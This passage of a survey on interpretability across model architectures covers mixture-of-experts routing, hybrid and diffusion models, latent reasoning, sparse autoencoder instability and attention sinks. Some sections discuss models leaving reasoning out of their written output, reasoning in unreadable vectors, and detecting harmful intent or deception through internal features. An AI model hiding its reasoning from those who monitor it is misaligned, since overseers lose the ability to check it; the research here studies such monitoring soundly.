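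In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the usual feed-forward layer. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Barez and colleagues cite models with 8 experts per layer and others with 256 or more. They warn that a patch in one layer may change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect would combine the effect of the patch itself with that of the changed selection.

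An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a later layer runs one of two experts. Expert A raises the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by 1.0, and expert B lowers it by 0.5. The rest of the model contributes 2.0. The router scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.8, so it picks A. A researcher then patches an earlier activation. The patch itself adds 0.3 to the logit difference, but it also changes the router's scores to 1.7 for A and 1.9 for B.

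| Run | Expert | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Patched, expert held fixed | A | 2.0 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 3.3 |
| Patched, router free | B | 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.8 |

The patch contributes +0.3 and the switch of experts contributes −1.5, for a total effect of −1.2. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the patched-in value counts against the right answer, although it helps whenever the router stays with A. Researchers can legitimately hold the expert fixed to measure what the value contributes along the path the model originally took, or leave the router free to measure what would happen if the value were different.

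Gradient estimates, which Tigges and colleagues used to search many copies of Pythia with little compute, have a further problem because they describe the effect of a very small change, which here leaves A in front. The estimate would be close to +0.3 and would miss the switch.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it. They replaced experts in up to three layers and tried to predict the change in the logit difference between two answers. With a refined gradient method, the average error was 0.0553 in Qwen and 0.1215 in Gemma. When they held the choice of experts in later layers fixed, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. The average effect kept more than 90% of its size, so switching experts accounted for nearly all the error but little of the average effect. Taking twenty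 gradient samples instead of five barely reduced the error.

Xu and colleagues then built a predictor that estimates which experts the model will switch to. Compared with the gradient method, it reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and 22% to 47% on Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But it currently takes more computation than making each patch and running the model. Gradient estimates were attractive mainly because they took little computation, so researchers who study these models may do better to run the patches.

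Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether a fact depends on a single expert. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, found a layer whose original output helped restore the right answer, and then restored the contributions of single experts. They held the routing fixed, so their results cover only the direct effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for about half of the layer's average effect and did more than the other active experts. In Mixtral-8x7B, which picks 2 of 8 experts, the candidate expert did worse than the other active one, but the pair the router had chosen beat other pairs.

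The two models also differ in their training data, tokenizers and much else, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of experts alone. In circuit research, "this layer matters" may be the most precise true statement available for one model but not for another. Describing what an expert is for is also difficult. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that no single concept explains when a router picks a given expert, though a combination of several learned features explains it fairly well.

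### Who does what in a hybrid

Purely recurrent models struggle to retrieve exact details from long texts, as tests of the Based architecture showed. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes the usual remedy of putting a few full attention layers among many recurrent ones. The hybrid can then recall about as well as a transformer while using a fraction of the memory.

Early experiments suggested a strict division of labour between attention and recurrent layers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing would give 25%, while results on tests of knowledge stayed at about 70%. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in a long text and asked three hybrids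 to find it. Every model scored zero when all its attention heads were silenced, even when the prompt repeated the text, but retrieval was nearly perfect with about 15% of the heads left on. They concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

The experiment shows that retrieval needs attention, but not that attention is enough by itself. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested whether it is enough in two other hybrid families, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Their prompts contained a list such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and asked for the value of one item. When they removed only the first recurrent layer and kept all the attention, accuracy fell to 5% or less.

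Zeng and colleagues also found that a later group of three recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B computes what to look for, and the attention layer just after them looks up the answer. They ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the three layers' output at the final token from the first run into the second. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question.

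An ablation would have missed this because later attention layers compensated. With the three layers removed, the original attention layer almost stopped attending to the right entry, but the model still gave the right answer every time on the main prompt format. GPT-2's backup name movers hid the role of other heads in a similar way, so ablation had this weakness before it was applied to hybrids.

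In the most striking experiment, Zeng and colleagues replaced the layers in Granite4.0-1B, which uses a version of Mamba, with the corresponding layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses a different kind of recurrence. They fitted simple linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors but changed no weights in either. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they left the gap empty and 24% when they filled it with only a linear map. This result is good evidence that two separately trained models learned the same step. The similarity scores in *Convergence Without Understanding* lacked this kind of direct test.

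Transplanting layers from Granite4.0-7B worked less well, raising Qwen3.5-9B's score only from 35% to 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model under the same test conditions. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion weights, one group of recurrent layers guided all the main lookups, while in the 27-billion and 35-billion versions several groups shared this role. Removing those groups did no harm in the 27-billion model but cut accuracy to 34% in the 35-billion model, which also uses a mixture of experts. A researcher who had studied only the small models would have expected a single group to control the answer in the large ones.

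### Diffusion models and the missing next token

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and predicts every position at once, rather than writing from left to right. It keeps the tokens it predicts with fairly high confidence, replaces the others with new random ones and repeats this, usually 12 to 16 times. Each step passes on both the tokens and, for every position, an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

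This causes problems for the standard measurements. Barez and colleagues note that many studies treat the predicted next token as a sign of what the model is doing, for instance "yes" or "no" in reply to a malicious request. The logit difference also depends on predicting a token at a known position. In the name task, it compares "Mary" and "John" as candidates for one position, which the model fills once. In a diffusion model, the answer's position may not be settled yet, and the token that scores higher at one step may score lower at the next.

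An example from Engels, McDougall and colleagues' *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows both problems. They asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining. At the third step, the model's prediction was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the choice affected the position of every later word. At the fourth step, it favoured 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in its reasoning later in the text and corrected the answer to 8. The logit difference between "8" and "9" would have been negative at the fourth step and positive at the seventh. At the third, the same position might have held the first digit of "12", so the comparison would have had no clear meaning.

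Engels and colleagues therefore studied how the predictions change from step to step. They first calculated the longest chain of computation the model can carry out between points where people can read its state. This chain can be up to 28.6 times as long as in the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size if the vectors passed between steps are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they are readable.

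The logit lens helped to show which figure is more accurate. Engels and colleagues restricted the information in each vector to tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on mathematics, science and coding tests. More than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position. So most of what passes between steps is human-readable guesses about the final text.

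The same lens didn't work well on the layers within a step, and Engels and colleagues don't know why. They list patching between steps and circuit analysis as future work. They also found that the final text can leave out part of the reasoning. In one case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold".

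Engels and colleagues stress that part of the good result may be due to this model's particular design. DiffusionGemma builds the vectors it passes on out of token vectors, which tends to make them readable. Another diffusion model might not do this, or its training might make its vectors harder to read.

### Reasoning in vectors

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A latent-reasoning model instead feeds a vector back into itself at each step, so there is no text to read. In late 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model of this kind in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* The model solved three-step arithmetic problems using six such vectors. They used the logit lens and other standard techniques to find the two intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors.

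Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, got a more mixed result on two designs, Coconut and CODI. They could decode a sensible chain of reasoning for most of the correct answers, but only for a minority of the wrong ones. Wrong answers might come from bad reasoning or from none, but either way the method helps least when something has gone wrong. They also found that the models often didn't need the vectors, and on logic tests could give the same answers without them. Researchers should therefore check that a vector affects the answer before working out what it contains.

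Some people expect latent reasoning to make interpretability easier. The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that such models compress a whole thought into one vector, and that written reasoning will become unreliable as models grow anyway. It concedes that the best public examples are only about the size of GPT-2 and handle narrow tasks. The successes so far are therefore weak evidence about a large model trained to do most of its thinking this way.

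### What depends on the architecture

Barez and colleagues leave open which results are specific to transformers. They think the field's aims are largely independent of architecture, but its best-known methods are not. For recurrent models, they want to know how information enters and leaves the state, whether the state stores several features in superposition, and how to trace causes from one update to the next. They also suggest that circuits might be easier to separate in image classifiers, where each neuron receives input from only a small area of the image. They take early theoretical work comparing transformers with other architectures as a sign that several findings apply beyond transformers.

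In the experiments, methods that read or change the residual stream transferred to recurrent models with little or no alteration, but methods that follow information between positions, or that score a single next token, had to be adapted or replaced. Whether a finding carries over to another architecture seems to depend more on the task than on the model's components. For example, Transformers and Mamba have few components in common, but both retrieve facts around the end of a name, apparently because reading left to right allows few alternatives.

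This matters because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their architectures, though outsiders can look at the open models they release. Google has published a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model and DiffusionGemma, and Barez and colleagues list OpenAI among the developers that have adopted mixture-of-experts designs. This shows that the companies can build such models, but not which designs they use in their main products.

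Outsiders can learn a little more from a closed model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues describe most leading systems as left-to-right models that reason in ordinary language, but the written reasoning may not be complete. They cite tests by Greenblatt in 2026 in which recent models combined two or three facts without writing any steps. Outsiders can use such tests to measure how much reasoning a closed model does without writing it down, but not to identify its architecture, since a larger transformer and a model that runs its layers several times might improve in the same way.

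Even if a company revealed a model's general design, outsiders couldn't predict the details from it, as the differences between large and small Qwen3.5 models show. Their most useful claims about closed models are therefore conditional, such as Sen Sharma and colleagues' prediction about left-to-right models, which a company's own staff could check. A finding that holds in transformers, Mamba and hybrids is a better basis for such a claim than one that holds in nine training runs of Pythia. The designs may also change again. Engels and colleagues think developers have a reason to move to latent reasoning, because text discards much of what a model has computed. They add that training on human text makes reasoning in words hard to give up, and they ask developers to repeat their tests on each new design.

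## Sparse autoencoders: feature lists that must be rebuilt for each model

Circuit studies can show that an attention head copies something from one word to another, but they often don't show what it copies. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, found the heads in Chinchilla that pick the right letter but could describe only roughly what information those heads use. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe such information. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of weights. Each list covers one layer of one model, so anyone who relies on these lists has to make new ones when the model changes.

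### How an SAE works

Individual neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that fires for cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 768 neurons has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. If only a few features occur in any one passage, the model can give each feature its own direction with only a little interference, and every neuron then contributes to many features.

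Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model represents French text by the direction (1, 0), legal text by (0, 1) and recipes by (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to French text and recipes, and the second to legal text and recipes, so neither stands for recipes alone.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

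z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The list is much longer than the layer is wide, and 16,384 features for GPT-2's 768 activations is a typical size. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by α, a number researchers choose. This term pushes most strengths to zero. Without it, such a long list of features could rebuild the activations in countless ways, few of them meaningful.

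For the two-neuron layer, the encoder might compute these strengths:

- French: ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- Legal: ReLU(h₂ − 1.5·h₁)
- Recipe: ReLU(2.5·h₁ + 2.5·h₂ − 5)

Given the activations (1.2, 1.6), the encoder returns 0 for French, 0 for legal and 2 for recipe. The decoder multiplies the recipe direction by 2, which gives exactly (1.2, 1.6). The loss is therefore just the sparsity term, which with α = 0.1 is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. French at 1.2 and legal at 1.6 would also reproduce the activations exactly, but the loss would be 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, so training favours the single feature. The sparsity term assumes that features rarely occur together. Recipe may be the wrong choice here, since a French contract could produce the same two numbers.

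The sparsity term also makes the SAE understate the strength of its features. If the recipe strength drops from 2 to 1.95, the squared error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.195, for a slightly lower total of 0.1975. Several newer variants avoid this. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and ignore anything below it.

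Training produces unnamed directions. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads passages that activate it and looks for what they have in common.

The directions an SAE finds have meaning only in the layer it was trained on. Another model may have layers of a different width, and even a model with the same design can represent the same information along different directions if it was trained from a different starting point. Neighbouring layers within a model also need separate lists. To compare two small models, *Towards Universality* used 12 SAEs for a 12-layer Pythia and 24 for a 24-layer Mamba.

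### Different lists from the same model

If a model used one fixed set of features, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

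The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs the features one to one and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features passed. In a larger SAE, with 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

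Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately where it would fire. The closest feature in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other SAE would probably not have found the first feature.

Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with the sparsity penalty. In their own tests, that setup also gave steadier results than TopK. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

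In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar decoder direction. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. Just over half of the features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than the earlier ones partly because the test ignored the encoder and the feature lists were half as long.

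| SAE variant | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The variants that reconstructed the activations best were the least stable, and researchers had adopted TopK because it reconstructs them well. More training reduced the share of features that almost never recurred, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

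The unstable features mattered less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, to account for unstable features firing less often. Deleting the stable features damaged both the reconstructed activations and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to pick out superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

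Unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of the activation space in every run, although their directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature found in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. So instability can arise even if the underlying features are real. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

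The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With only 5 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but just 2% of its features closely matched reference features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that retraining would produce the same features.

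Researchers may not always need many runs to find out which features are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the method ranks them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a method that uses only how often each feature fires. In the same experiments, about 64% of features were stable when the SAE used 64 features per token, but almost none were when it used 256.

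This instability appears even when the model stays the same. A label such as "feature 12314 detects legal citations" describes one SAE, which only approximates one layer of the model. Biderman and colleagues cite the seed results as a reason to be cautious about treating an SAE as a stand-in for the model.

### Reusing a list on a related model

SAEs are easiest to reuse between a base model and the chat model made from it. Developers train the base model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models. They then ran each chat model with that layer's activations replaced by the base SAE's reconstruction.

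In Mistral-7B, the chat model predicted text almost as well with the base model's SAE as with its own, though the base SAE needed more active features per token. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. Transfer also failed on a few unusually large activations (less than 1% of the total), mostly at the marker that opens a text. Most tests excluded these activations because the errors on them spread to later predictions.

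They solved the second problem by training the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model. It was then about as good as a chat SAE they had trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer features at a time.

This is a large saving, but Kissane and colleagues judged success mainly by reconstruction and left a feature-by-feature comparison to future work. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, a small SAE passed the reconstruction test even though hardly any of its features matched. A label written for the base model may well still fit the chat model, since the SAE's directions start out the same, but Kissane and colleagues' results don't establish this.

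Something similar may work between models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (2025) fits a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one model's residual stream to another's and uses it to transfer the SAE's weights. The larger model's SAE still had to be trained, but in one case, starting from a small model's SAE reduced the compute needed for that training by 50%.

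### Similar features in separately trained models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a looser kind of similarity between models. Two models' features might point in different directions but still be arranged in the same way, just as a city map shows the same layout when turned upside down. The researchers paired features that fired on the same tokens, then tested whether one model's set of directions could be lined up with the other's.

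The best reported match was between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. It scored 0.70 on SVCCA, which measures how well linear transformations can align two sets of vectors, while random pairs scored 0.009. On a stricter measure that compares the distances between features, the same layers scored only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer never did better than chance. This is evidence against the common view that models are most alike in their early processing, although the researchers suspect that the first layer contains few meaningful features.

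These scores cover only selected feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features shared one partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained. The result is good evidence that models have some feature groups in common, such as those for emotions or dates, but it provides little evidence about the features the researchers removed.

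*Towards Universality* compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. They repeated this with a second Pythia trained from another random seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| What differed | Average best correlation |
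|---|---|
| Only the SAE's training | 0.81 |
| The SAE and the model's random seed | 0.76 |
| The SAE, the model's training and the architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowered the average agreement between feature lists from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model from a new seed lowered it by another 0.05, and switching to a different architecture lowered it by 0.02 more. By this measure, most of the disagreement between the lists for a transformer and for Mamba comes from the SAEs rather than from the models.

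Simple features matched more closely across the two models than complex ones, a difference the averages don't show. Pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly features that fire on a single token, such as a suffix or a digit. Pairs with a more complex theme usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because both features fired on the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Single-token features are the least surprising ones for two models to share, especially since these two split text into tokens the same way. Still, the same procedure found almost no correlation between the two models' neurons, so the SAEs revealed a similarity that comparing neurons would have missed.

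### The Platonic representation hypothesis

There is also a general argument that models should agree more as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats an image and its caption as two such shadows of the same event.

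Huh and colleagues measured how similar two models were by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item in a set, they found the k items closest to it inside each model and calculated how much the two groups overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were also more alike. On Wikipedia images and their captions, language models that predicted text better also shared more nearest neighbours with vision models.

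Huh and colleagues offer several reasons for this. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, so fewer candidates remain as the number of tasks grows. Larger models are also more likely to be able to reach the best representation, whereas two small models may settle on different imperfect ones. They acknowledge a limit, because different senses can carry different information. Touch, for example, reveals an object's shape but not its colour.

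If they are right, findings should carry over better between future models than between past ones. Trott draws this conclusion about mechanisms, and it fits his finding that larger Pythia models agreed slightly more closely in timing. Paulo and Belrose's results don't really conflict with Trott's, although their SAEs for Llama 3 8B agreed less than those for the much smaller Pythia. The Llama SAEs also had four times as many features, and SAEs with more features agreed less even on Pythia.

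Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned the measurements. They showed that two completely unrelated models can get a similarity score well above zero, and that the score rises with model size for two reasons:

- For measures such as CKA, which *Convergence Without Understanding* also used, the score expected by chance grows roughly with the width of the layers divided by the number of test items. For neighbour overlap it is only k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 items, that is about 1%, whatever the width.
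- Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models allow 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's items so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, then recalculated the score, redoing the search for the best layers each time. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. Vision and language models still had overlapping neighbours, but the distances between neighbours no longer matched. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are close to each other.

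Others disputed this within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for picking the best layers can itself make the global trend disappear, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree on what the models are converging towards.

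All sides accept that neighbour overlap increases as models improve. This overlap is a reason to expect that researchers can fit a map between two models, but it doesn't mean that they can use one model's SAE feature list for the other unchanged. Two models can both represent "contract" as close to "lease" while their SAEs divide legal language into different features.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

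A more basic worry is that a list of sensible-looking features may be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues report that in 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and a language model could still write plausible descriptions of the resulting features. One likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector. An SAE trained on such a network can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and that description will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

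*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2026) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce similarly convincing explanations of random networks. The BERT neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning were an earlier case of a similar problem. The paper recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

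Gerasimov and colleagues found a test that separates a trained model from a random one. They trained SAEs with the same settings on the real GPT-2 and on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, but few of those features recurred when the team retrained the SAE with another seed. A feature that recurs is therefore better evidence of something learned than a feature that is easy to describe.

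### The harmful-intent result and work since then

In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, SAEs were worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests.

The probe had an advantage because researchers train probes on labelled examples of the one thing they want to detect, and a probe can use any direction in the activations. An SAE has to build its feature list before anyone says which concept will matter, so it may divide harmful intent among many narrow features or lose part of it in the reconstruction error. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. In an example that Paulo and Belrose describe, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because another feature already covers that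 word. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss such cases.

The result is strong evidence against using SAEs where good labelled examples exist. It doesn't test their more distinctive use, finding concepts that nobody thought to label. It also has little to do with how long findings last, because a probe is just as tied to one layer of one model as an SAE is, though a probe takes far less data and computing power to rebuild.

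Other groups continued to work on SAEs, and in October 2026 Ghosh and colleagues still described them as widely used. Some researchers changed what the SAE has to reconstruct. A transcoder, for example, predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features in one part of the model produce features in another. Barez and colleagues cover both transcoders and crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for several layers or models.

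Crosscoders address the problem of replaced models by learning one shared list of features for two models. Each feature has one direction in each model, so researchers can see which concepts fine-tuning changed without matching two separate lists. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version. Earlier work had found concepts that seemed to have no direction in the base model, but the sparsity term can create false differences of this kind, and Minder and colleagues worked on removing them.

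Another approach is to make the lists more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires several training runs instead of one. It makes the list more reproducible for one model, but doesn't make it apply to the next.

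### Whether automation solves the problem

It may not matter that the old list stops applying if software can build and label a new one for every model. Much of the work is already automatic. A language model usually writes a description of each feature, then uses it to predict which new passages will make the feature fire. The description's score is based on how often those predictions are right.

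Building feature lists now takes less training data, at least for related models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, researchers typically train SAEs on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens, whereas Kissane and colleagues adapted an existing one with 5 million. Labelling the features takes additional work. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 200 passages. For their Llama SAE, with 131,000 features, that would mean about 26 million judgements for one layer and more than 800 million for all 32. A company that already runs language models on a large scale could do this, but most outside researchers would have reason to label only part of the list.

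The quality of the labels is a bigger problem than their cost. The automatic score doesn't measure what researchers most need to know, and it can be high even for features of an untrained network. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an SAE's training data. Picking unusually varied activations gave better description scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but random sampling gave more accurate reconstructions. Software that chose SAEs only by their description scores would therefore often pick the less faithful one.

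AI systems can already help with some of the checks. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the written descriptions of features, it predicted with 88% accuracy which were stable. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research programme, but they also propose guardrails and include a role for human analysis.

It is also hard to tell whether an AI agent has done a whole investigation correctly. If the circuit has been published, such as the one for completing names, the agent may remember the answer. It can't have memorized the features of a newly trained SAE, but nobody knows the correct answer for one either, so evaluators have to rely on controls such as random networks and repeated seeds.

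Trott argues that even with full automation, researchers would need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of so many separate descriptions. He adds that such a theory would itself be a sign of progress in the field.

The instability of SAEs makes comparing models even harder. Suppose a company builds a new feature list for each model and finds a feature for deception in this year's model that was missing from last year's. The new model may have learned something, or last year's SAE may have missed the feature, as about a third of the features in Paulo and Belrose's nine runs appeared in only one SAE. To find out which, the company would have to retrain the old model's SAE several times. It could skip that work if it only wanted to monitor this year's model and had checked that the feature tracks deception.

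## Attention sinks: an analysis result that changed later architectures

Researchers have seen attention sinks in many families of transformer, whereas an SAE's feature list is specific to one model. Some developers have since changed the design of new models in ways that reduce or remove the sinks.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the model's attention although it carries little meaning. In most language models it is the first token of the text, whatever that token is. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. In BERT, the main sink is the marker between sentences. Clark and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that this marker received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. They estimated that attending to it more or less would hardly change BERT's output, and suggested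 that heads attend to it when their function doesn't apply.

### Why doing nothing is difficult for a head

An induction head has nothing to copy when the current word is new, but it can't switch itself off. It gives each token j a score s_j, based on how well the query matches that token's key, and then converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

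These weights always add up to 1. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so the head always adds something.

Suppose there are four tokens, and their values are single numbers: 0.1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output |
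|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to copy, no sink | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 2.28 |
| Nothing to copy, first token is a sink | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.980, then 0.007 each | 0.16 |
| Third token is relevant, first token is a sink | 5, 0, 10, 0 | 0.007, 0.000, 0.993, 0.000 | 2.98 |

A sink lets an attention head output almost nothing, rather than an average of irrelevant tokens, unless some other token scores much higher. This works only if the sink's key matches nearly every query and its value is close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found both properties in the first token of Llama 3 8B.

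The first token is a convenient sink because it is the only one that every token can attend to. In language models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

### Dropping the first tokens from a long text

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the name and gave this explanation. They were trying to run chatbots through very long conversations. A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use keeps growing. The obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent tokens, but the models broke down as soon as the first few were gone. The team measured this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

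| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks instead of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

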